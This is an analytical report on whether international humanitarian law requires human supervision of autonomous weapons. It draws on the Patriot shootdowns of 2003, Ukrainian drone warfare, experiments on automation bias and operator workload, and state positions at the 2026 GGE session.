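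But most of these weapons work in conditions that make supervision easy. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and a crew beside the weapon can stop it with a switch, without a radio link. A munition circling over a road 20 kilometres away is much harder to supervise. The SIPRI survey counted weapon models, so it doesn't show what share of strikes had a supervisor.

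### Guns that defend ships and vehicles

Close-in weapon systems are radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base. Active protection systems protect tanks by destroying a rocket or missile just before it hits. Both have little time to work, roughly the distance at which they detect the incoming weapon divided by its speed. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from about 28 kilometres away, beyond which the curve of the Earth hides it. The speeds below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

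| Incoming weapon | Assumed speed | Distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile, at the radar horizon | 300 m/s | 28 km | 93 seconds |
| The same missile, near the range of the gun | 300 m/s | 2 km | 7 seconds |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile, at the radar horizon | 900 m/s | 28 km | 31 seconds |
| The same missile, near the range of the gun | 900 m/s | 2 km | 2 seconds |
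| Guided anti-tank missile | 250 m/s | 2 km | 8 seconds |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 250 m/s | 100 m | 0.4 seconds |

With 93 seconds, a ship's operator can check whether the object might be a friendly aircraft and hold fire if so. With 31 seconds, the operator can probably still do this if the necessary information is already on the screen. Two seconds allows only a reflex. Nobody can supervise the interception of a grenade fired from 100 metres away, because people need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

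A tank crew can still decide when the system is on. The explosion that destroys an incoming rocket can injure people near the tank, so a crew driving through a crowd may want to switch the system off. They can also switch it off after it has fired at the wrong thing. The ICRC reports that both kinds of defence let the user cancel or suspend an attack, but against the fastest threats the user can only prevent the next shot.

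Supervising these weapons requires few extra resources because the crew is already there. The greater risk is that a supervisor stops the gun when it should have fired. There is little public evidence of how often supervisors have prevented harm to civilians, who are seldom near a warship in battle.

The ICRC argues that an attacker can't use the speed of its own weapon as an excuse. That argument has little force for missile defences, which have to react fast enough to stop the enemy's missile. It applies better to a munition that searches for parked trucks and strikes within two seconds of finding one, because its designers could usually have made it wait.

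### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires guided interceptor missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist, draws on more than 35 years of work on the system, much of it for the US Army. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The operator can also abort an interceptor after launch.

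Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but began using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because operators could not control each engagement fast enough. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 3 to 4 minutes and 6 to 7 minutes for two Iraqi missiles. A crew has less time than that because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must then reach it.

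On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that, as the Tornado descended towards its base, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic request for identification, received no reply and fired. Because the crew made the decision, the system may not have been acting as an autonomous weapon, but they based their decision on the computer's classification.

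The inquiry found many causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world but could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace and one set of identification codes. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators concluded that the battery crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

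Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each launch. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

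Accounts differ on who was to blame. Investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News report. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley regards the board's judgment as hindsight and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that US Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

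Supervision was possible but failed in both cases. The Tornado's crew died because the operators had a minute to act but lacked the information they needed. In the other case, the operators could have prevented the strike with the standby setting or the abort command. The standby setting failed because the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, what making a launcher ready would do, and nobody used the abort command.

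The setting also made mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But because there were so few real targets, these made up 2 of its 11 engagements (18 per cent). An Army general described the supervisor's problem to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A supervisor in such conditions has to stay alert through thousands of harmless tracks, which experiments on automation bias suggest people do badly.

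The automatic mode also protected people. The Defense Science Board judged at least eight of the nine engagements successful, and the Iraqi missiles caused no damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The Board still recommended giving operators more control through new software, displays and training.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The rule would have prevented both incidents if the Air Force had recognised the aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, and Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of combat. The coalition was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

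The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, however, it did not lengthen training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar errors continued in tests. Hawley considers a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew fully automated in practice, even if someone is at the controls.

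Article 57 protects civilians, so the deaths of allied aircrew did not in themselves breach it. But a crew that mistakes an allied jet for a missile could make the same mistake about an airliner. Narrower classification criteria, working communications and better training were all practicable and would have helped these operators, though better training would have meant keeping soldiers in the job for longer. An attacker who provides an operator but neglects these measures has probably not taken every feasible precaution.

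### Calling off a weapon in flight

A loitering munition gives its operator far more time than a missile defence battery does. If the munition searches for half an hour and the link works, the operator can watch the road throughout and needs to react quickly only when the munition finds something. The ICRC reports that operators of supervised autonomous weapons can divert or deactivate them and, in many cases, check the target before the attack.

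Controllers can also divert some cruise missiles. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk have a two-way satellite link that lets controllers assign a different target during flight. This narrows the difference between a missile and a crewed aircraft, but the link is useful only if someone is also watching the target.

In one documented case, operators could have aborted a Patriot interceptor in flight but did not, and it hit the F/A-18. Aborts that saved civilians are harder to document, partly because they leave no wreckage and rarely lead to an inquiry, so the public record probably makes supervisors look worse than they are. NATO suspended its attacks on convoys in Yugoslavia in 1999, which shows that staying in contact can prevent further harm, although the weapons were crewed aircraft.

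Ukraine's naval drones, which are boats packed with explosives and have been used against Russian warships, show that an operator can stay connected over long distances. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Starlink satellite network as a key part of the drones' communications. On land, Ukraine had as many as 200,000 Starlink terminals by October 2025. Links on this scale are therefore practicable for at least one army at war.

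The links also have disadvantages. Russian forces learned to find the terminals by their white casings and heat, and attacked them with artillery and loitering munitions, so Ukrainian soldiers began to bury and camouflage them. Ukraine also depends on a private company that could restrict the service. Ukraine evidently thought the links worth these risks.

### Drones in Ukraine

Radio links are much less dependable near the front. Most of the small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Kostiuk and colleagues report that jamming or terrain often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Jamming also affects weapons that rely on satellite navigation. At the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, it reduced the accuracy of Excalibur guided artillery shells from 70 per cent to 6 per cent.

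Armies have responded with terminal guidance, in which a small computer with a camera flies the drone's final approach after the pilot has chosen a target. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast in the image, while more advanced ones use machine learning to recognise types of object. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The starting rate is low partly because of jamming and partly because less skilled pilots miss.

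According to the news site Trench Art, large-scale use of AI targeting began with FPV drones in 2025 and spread to medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes footage that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. In the footage, the system completes an attack despite a disrupted signal.

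A drone that follows a target its pilot has selected is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. But if the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the strike. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, during which a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 280 metres. A pilot who has lost the link is in much the same position as a gun crew whose shell is in the air, in that someone has just looked at the target and there is little time for the situation to change.

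The time that drones fly unsupervised after losing their link may be getting longer. CSIS found that automatic target recognition worked at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and at up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. At 25 metres per second, a drone that lost its link 2 kilometres from its target would fly for 80 seconds without a supervisor.

Russia and Ukraine both also use drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them as they fly. The fibre carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or to reveal the pilot's position. The Atlantic Council describes a range of over 30 kilometres with very clear video, and credits these drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk unsustainable. Their use weakens the argument that supervising drones until impact is not feasible under heavy jamming. That argument would be strong if radio were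 the only link, because an army would then have to give up most of its successful strikes to maintain supervision.

The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. Kostiuk and colleagues give cable lengths of 5 to 15 kilometres for the drones that appeared in 2024. By early 2026, Russian models were flying 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 or even 65. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that reels of up to 100 kilometres were on sale in Russia in November 2026. Reel length is not the same as useful combat range, because the fibre makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control.

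Many units evidently accept those disadvantages. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives lower shares for April 2026, 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia. The National Guard is one part of Ukraine's forces, so its share may be unusually high.

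Jamming by itself therefore no longer makes supervision impracticable. A unit whose fibre-optic drones can reach the target can keep an operator connected, and would need another reason not to. One such reason is the length of fibre needed for a long search. A munition that circles for half an hour at 100 kilometres an hour would need 50 kilometres of fibre, which it would lay in loops across the area. Fibre suits a fairly direct flight to a known place much better than a long search, although civilians most need someone watching during a long search.

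For a link to protect civilians, the operator must also want to spare them. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the American Institute for the Study of War (ISW), lists "human safari" tactics among Russia's methods, alongside fibre-optic drones. In these tactics, drone pilots hunt individual people, including civilians. The pilots can see whom they are about to hit, so better links would not help their victims.

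Poor links have sometimes limited how an army uses its machines rather than leading it to give them more autonomy. Ukraine's armed ground robots have serious communication problems, and even Starlink can fail under trees. Kostiuk and colleagues found that soldiers still controlled most of these robots manually or semi-autonomously at short range, and that developers were not using AI to let the robots attack people or vehicles by themselves. Groups of coordinated drones usually had only three to eight members, partly because larger groups overload the network.

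The KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise found in March 2026 that people still made the key decisions in most military uses of AI in Ukraine. That may be changing, at least in Russia. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance can mean only navigation, so the attack alone doesn't show that machines chose the targets. But a long-range drone that chooses its own target over a city, with nobody able to stop it, is far more dangerous to civilians than a drone that finishes the last 20 seconds of a pilot's attack.

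### What military practice can prove

If one army supervises a type of weapon in combat, supervision is practicable for that army in those conditions. Another army with the same equipment, facing similar jamming, will find it hard to claim that supervision is impossible. An army without the equipment can still make that claim about its current attacks, but it will find the claim harder to make about weapons it buys later. The spread of fibre-optic drones since 2024 shows how quickly feasibility can change, so a commander who relies on an old assessment may be wrong.

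Practice is much weaker evidence that supervision is legally required. Customary law depends on why states act as well as what they do, and armed forces have many non-legal reasons to keep an operator, such as to avoid shooting down their own aircraft or wasting expensive missiles. The US Air Force restricted Patriot after the system had killed allied and American aircrew, and Ukrainian units adopted fibre-optic control links because jammed drones miss. American policy has long required "positive human control" over automated air defences, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the phrase. A government can also adopt such a policy without thinking that international law demands it.

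When an army uses an autonomous weapon without supervision, it may believe that the law permits this, or it may have decided that supervision was not feasible in that attack. The second explanation is compatible with a duty to supervise when feasible. Telling the two apart requires knowing what reasons governments give.

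## Experiments on whether supervisors notice and stop errors

An operator with a working link protects civilians only by noticing a mistaken strike and stopping it. The conditional duty applies only where supervision would reduce civilian harm, so whether it applies depends partly on how well people supervise. Experiments can measure this.

In the bus case, the operator might not notice that the vehicle is a bus, or might notice something odd but trust the munition's classification. The second error is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. The operator might also stop a munition that was diving on a real troop carrier. Most experiments test whether people defer to a machine that gives them wrong advice. Few test whether people would spot an error without being asked, and none of the experiments below had people watch a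 weapon search for half an hour and stop it when necessary.

### Deferring to a machine that is wrong

In an early experiment, reported in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering undergraduates to choose which redirectable Tomahawk cruise missile to send to a new target. The US Navy was still designing the missile at the time. The students had about 90 minutes of training and worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. Each did the task once with the table alone and once with symbols ranking the computer's top three missiles. For half the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because they had intelligence that its algorithm could not take into account.

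The recommendations made the students faster but not significantly more accurate overall, and the students made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. Cummings and Guerlain therefore decided that the next prototype should list the missiles able to reach the target but not recommend one. They cite a similar result from pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice helped the pilots, but those given wrong advice did worse than those given none.

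In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from its shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more than none does. However, these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on the AI, not mistakes.

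In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and civilians in 18 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets were also volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

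Other experiments found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people tell enemies from civilians and then discuss each choice with a robot. Participants tended to reverse their identifications when the robot disagreed, although it disagreed at random. They had little other information, since they had seen eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, according to the Houston Herald.

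Experts can be just as deferential to automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Radiologists don't have to read mammograms at high speed, so time pressure probably doesn't fully explain this deference.

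The radiologists had also just seen the software get ten cases right in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Similarly, an operator who has watched a munition correctly identify forty troop carriers has good reason to trust it, and may be least suspicious when it attacks the bus.

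One remedy is to have operators identify the vehicle themselves before they see the munition's classification. The West Point cadets had to commit to an answer first, and Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. This takes time, so it suits a munition that can circle once more before striking, but not a gun intercepting a missile. Experience and training also seem to help, but they are not enough by themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

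### Failing to notice

A recommendation that contradicts someone's answer prompts them to think again, but a supervised munition that dives without an alert gives its operator no such prompt. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not test whether people fail to act when the machine raises no alarm. If an operator notices half of a munition's mistakes and overrides it in 92 per cent of those cases, the operator prevents only 46 per cent of the mistaken strikes.

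An Australian experiment comes closer to testing perception. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had officer cadets play a gunner protecting colleagues by remote control. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those AI software would generate, and some labels were wrong. The researchers ran the test with 54 cadets and clear footage, then with 27 others and darker, blurred footage.

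The labels, whether right or wrong, made no significant difference in either round. The cadets decided correctly in 77.6 per cent of cases with clear footage and 69.4 per cent with blurred footage, so clearer footage probably helps.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the cadets were reluctant to fire. They report that with clear footage the cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. These figures don't fit the paper's statistical model, in which a cadet has only a 32 per cent chance of correctly sparing a wrongly labelled person in military clothing who is holding a camera. The percentages make more sense if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. In that case, about three in ten shots were aimed at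 someone harmless.

Many of these mistakes happened because the camera had an unusual shape. But soldiers also encounter unusual objects in war, and the cadets remained very confident even when they were wrong. An operator who is sure that a bus is a troop carrier will not pause long enough to check.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people looking for undersea threats, found that automatically highlighting possible targets on the screen did not improve detection when participants were alert. Fatigue did not worsen detection with the highlighting, but it made participants more confident in their false alarms. Shorter shifts might therefore help supervisors judge when to doubt themselves, while a better display alone might not.

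### Stopping strikes that were right

Some military personnel trust AI less than they trust people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a real system that recommends targets. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians were likely to die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says they found no evidence of automation bias, and that more detailed information eliminated the difference between the AI and the officers. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too much on one study.

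The result may not carry over to supervised weapons, which strike unless someone intervenes. If the same distrust led supervisors to intervene, they would stop more strikes, both correct and mistaken. The published summaries don't show how well participants told good recommendations from bad ones, so whether their caution would have saved civilians or only hindered lawful attacks is unclear.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed with them. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice that one would expect if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and an AI advised in four of the nine possible conditions.

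Distrust of machines can also lead to civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A supervisor who knows why the munition chose a vehicle, and how well it performed in tests, should stop fewer correct strikes. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. But this information also makes people more likely to accept mistakes, and Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Training supervisors to doubt the machine may instead lead them to stop correct strikes, and an army that tests them only on mistaken strikes could end up with operators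 who stop nearly everything.

### How many weapons one person can watch

In the bus case, the operator supervises only one munition. An army short of staff may want one person to watch ten, but supervision stops being useful at some number of munitions per operator.

Suppose each of ten munitions finds a target at a random moment during a half-hour search, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each target. For any one munition, the chance that its check will overlap with another is about 18 per cent. With twenty munitions, it is about a third. Real targets are less evenly spread. If the munitions reach an armoured column together, most may need checking within the same minute.

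Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67 per cent once they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator's attention. The main cause of delay was the operator's loss of awareness of the situation. Even under management by exception, in which a highly automated system needs the operator only when something unusual happens, estimated capacity fell by 36 per cent, so an operator expected to manage ten aircraft could manage only about six.

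One person can supervise many more machines if they give only general direction. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for an American military research programme. However, the person's workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold, and directing 100 robots is very different from checking whether each is about to hit the right vehicle.

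A sudden increase in the number of drones can also make operators less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. Hunt and colleagues say a universal limit is impractical because the number a person can manage depends so much on the task and the display. Even without such a limit, an army could avoid suddenly assigning an operator eight more munitions during a search.

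Software can also choose which cases a person sees. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) tested this with a simulated radar screen on which a program and a person sorted objects into hostile and non-hostile. For each object, the program estimated the expected loss from deciding by itself and from referring it to the person, allowing for the extra mistakes people make when they are busy. It then referred the objects for which the person's help would reduce the loss most. With 18 participants, this worked significantly better than choosing how many objects to refer without considering the program's observations of each one.

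A similar program could send an operator the five vehicles out of fifty that the munition classified with the lowest confidence. This would help if a bus was among the five, but the operator might never see a bus that the munition had misclassified with high confidence.

### Whether poor supervision defeats the duty

Some critics conclude that supervision is an ineffective safeguard. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias, short decision times and machine speed "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". If this is right, Article 57 cannot require supervision as a precaution.

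The evidence doesn't show that people generally defer to machines. West Point cadets usually resisted wrong advice, Australian cadets took little notice of wrong labels, and Israeli personnel were more sceptical of the AI than of their own officers. But these participants had not spent weeks watching a reliable weapon, and radiologists began to defer after only ten correct suggestions.

Most of these experiments test whether people decide worse with a faulty machine than they otherwise would, whereas the conditional duty depends on whether a weapon does less harm with a supervisor than without one. The software alone would have misrated every mammogram for which it gave the radiologists a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists still rated about a fifth of those mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones nearly half. That is poor performance for radiologists, but a supervisor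 who stopped a fifth of a munition's mistaken strikes, and few correct ones, would still save lives.

A supervisor who always defers makes the passengers no worse off, as long as nobody relies on that supervisor. But a commander may launch over a busier road because an operator will be watching. None of these experiments measured how much extra risk commanders accept when they expect supervision, and that risk could outweigh the benefit of the strikes that supervisors prevent. A commander who counts on an operator therefore needs a realistic estimate of how many mistakes that operator will catch.

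Poor performance can also support the opposite conclusion, that an attacker must take feasible steps to make supervision work, and this fits the treaty better. The number of munitions per operator, the picture on the screen and the length of a shift are part of how an army attacks, so they fall under the choice of "means and methods" in Article 57(2)(a)(ii). If halving the number of munitions per operator would help operators catch more mistakes without much military disadvantage, a unit that can do so should. Otherwise an attacker could escape the duty by supervising badly and then arguing that supervision doesn't work.

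This reasoning is limited because a commander cannot provide months of training just before an attack and may need the extra operators elsewhere. The experiments also do not show what proportion of mistakes a supervisor must catch before the law requires supervision.

Most of the participants were students, cadets or online volunteers, and their mistakes harmed no one. Holbrook's team tried to make the task feel serious by first showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Real operators might be more careful than these participants, or more frightened and tired. None of the experiments measured how many civilian deaths supervision would prevent.

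Armies could learn more by sending buses through their own exercises without warning the operators, and recording how often operators stop attacks on the buses and how often they stop attacks on real troop carriers. A government that has never run such a test has weak grounds for arguing that its operators would be useless.

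## State objections and what governments agreed in 2026

A government can object that supervision is impossible in some attacks, or that the law never requires it. The duty to supervise applies only where supervision is feasible, so examples of attacks where it is impossible do not refute the duty. The second objection would refute it if a government made a good case that Article 57 leaves the decision whether to supervise entirely to the attacker.

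Governments made both arguments at the GGE's final session, held in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations publishes transcripts of these meetings, but they are not official records. Speech-recognition software produces them, and it writes "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) and often drops the letter of a sub-paragraph, so some quotations may be slightly wrong.

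On Tuesday 1 September the delegates discussed four paragraphs of the draft. Paragraph 35 stated which law governs the weapons, and paragraph 36 called for "control and human judgment" to uphold that law. Paragraph 37 listed factors that affect what such control and judgment involve. Paragraph 38 listed measures for achieving them, including the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in time.

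### Weapons too fast for a person to stop

Several objections that day were to an Irish amendment. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, Ireland wanted paragraph 36 to require people to judge whether the weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and to keep the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland was concerned that a judgement made before activation becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates by itself. It said it was not asking for constant direct control, and that existing state practice already met its standard.

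In the bus case, the amendment would require someone to be able to call off the munition when the bus turns onto the road. It made no exception for attacks where this is not feasible, so it went further than the conditional duty.

According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore replied in the afternoon that this was "impossible to operationalise". It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to "intervene meaningfully". That is true of the fastest threats, such as a missile already close to a ship. But a munition that searches for half an hour gives a person far more time than a gun that has two seconds to hit a missile. Singapore's example shows that intervention is not feasible in some attacks, and Ireland could have met that objection by adding "where feasible".

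Norway did not think the amendment required constant control either. It read the amendment to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. A ship's crew makes one judgement when it switches its gun to automatic, and another when a friendly aircraft approaches and the gun must be off. The crew must be able to act at those moments, which usually come well before the last two seconds.

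Finland pointed out that every weapon has "a point of no return", after which nobody can abort the attack. For a loitering munition, that point comes near the end of its dive, so an operator can supervise nearly the whole search. Finland also said that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can abort at any point. This objection is more serious because, if correct, it may make an operator unnecessary. But the software can correct a mistake only if it detects it, and software that has just misidentified a bus as a troop carrier often won't.

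Finland and Germany suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system". Germany thought the words might imply constant direct oversight, which in its view IHL does not require. The deletion would remove much of what Ireland wanted, because a commander who could cancel the attack before launch but not after might then claim to have kept the necessary capacity.

### Links that fail and weapons that never had one

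Türkiye argued that some weapons must keep enough autonomy "to complete their mission or defend themselves when communications are degraded". It was discussing a related measure, which requires a person to authorise substantial changes to the weapon's targets or mission. The same reasoning applies to supervision, because a munition that always needs a person's attention is of little use against an enemy who can jam its link.

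Jamming can make supervision impracticable, although fibre-optic drones have weakened this excuse. Even then, it does not follow that the munition should carry on. Türkiye referred to completing the mission, which assumes that a munition will strike anyway if it loses its link. An attacker has to justify that default like any other choice of means. In the same debate, China mentioned that some small autonomous weapons instead deactivate automatically when they lose their connection.

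Radio signals barely penetrate seawater, which makes underwater weapons hard to supervise. Many torpedoes trail a wire through which the crew can steer them, but the wire has a limited length, and a weapon that patrols for days could not use one. Article 57(4) also requires only "reasonable" precautions at sea, so the case for supervision is weaker there than for attacks on land.

India said that it may not always be possible to deactivate these weapons, let alone in time, and called this "a design feature of the weapon system". It wanted the text to take account of each weapon's characteristics. India is right about a commander who has no other weapon, because a munition without a receiver can't receive a command to stop. But if the commander had another munition that could do the job, the first one's design only explains why the choice between them mattered. The ICRC's answer about weapons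 that are too fast applies equally to weapons that can't receive commands.

India also pointed out that operators can abort in several ways, including by redirecting the weapon to another target or purpose. This usefully corrects a draft that mentioned only deactivation and neutralisation. An operator who sees the bus doesn't need to destroy the munition if sending it back to circle over a field would save the passengers just as well.

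### Exposure, staffing and human error

Tuesday's debate barely covered two practical problems with human supervision, exposure of the operator and shortage of staff. Both count as military considerations when an attacker decides what is feasible. An enemy may trace an operator's transmissions, but a crew can often place its antenna some distance away, and a fibre-optic link emits no radio signal. A commander who has tried neither measure has a weaker case that the risk of exposure makes supervision infeasible.

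Türkiye and Czechia came closest to a staffing objection when they opposed limiting the number of times a weapon may strike by itself. Türkiye said the criterion "sits uneasily" with operations that coordinate many weapons. Czechia said that a defence against many incoming threats, for example, may have to fire many times in a very short period.

Unlike a defender, who can't choose how many missiles the enemy sends, an attacker can usually choose how many munitions to launch. If four operators supervise forty munitions launched together, each has ten to watch. Launching them in two waves reduces this to five, provided the first wave has finished before the second begins. The delay may give the enemy time to scatter, which could be a good reason to launch all forty at once. But the shortage of operators is partly a result of the plan of attack, so a commander should consider changing the plan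 before concluding that supervision is impracticable.

Russia came closest to arguing that human supervisors add error. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at the preparatory meeting the following week, Russia spoke of "big advantages" of autonomous weapons that could significantly reduce the negative effects of their use. Russia did not say that supervisors make these weapons worse, but if a weapon makes few mistakes, an operator who often stops it may do more harm than good.

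Whether supervisors increase civilian harm is a question of fact, and the experiments on supervisors don't support a general conclusion. If Russia had evidence that they increase it with a particular weapon, the conditional duty would not apply to that weapon. A general claim that autonomous weapons are accurate isn't enough, because a supervisor may still catch the mistakes they make.

### Whether the law requires a particular kind of control

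Türkiye objected that human control over the use of force is not "an established rule of customary international humanitarian law", because such a rule needs both consistent practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. The United States agreed that control and judgement do not have this status. It said they were part of how armed forces comply with IHL but "should not be legal rules or standards".

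These statements are good evidence against a customary rule that a person must control every use of force. They are weaker evidence against the conditional duty, which depends on the duty to take feasible precautions and not on such a rule. The United States said in the same speech that any use of these weapons is subject to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. A government can consistently deny that the law contains a standard of "human control" and accept that a commander must sometimes use an available link.

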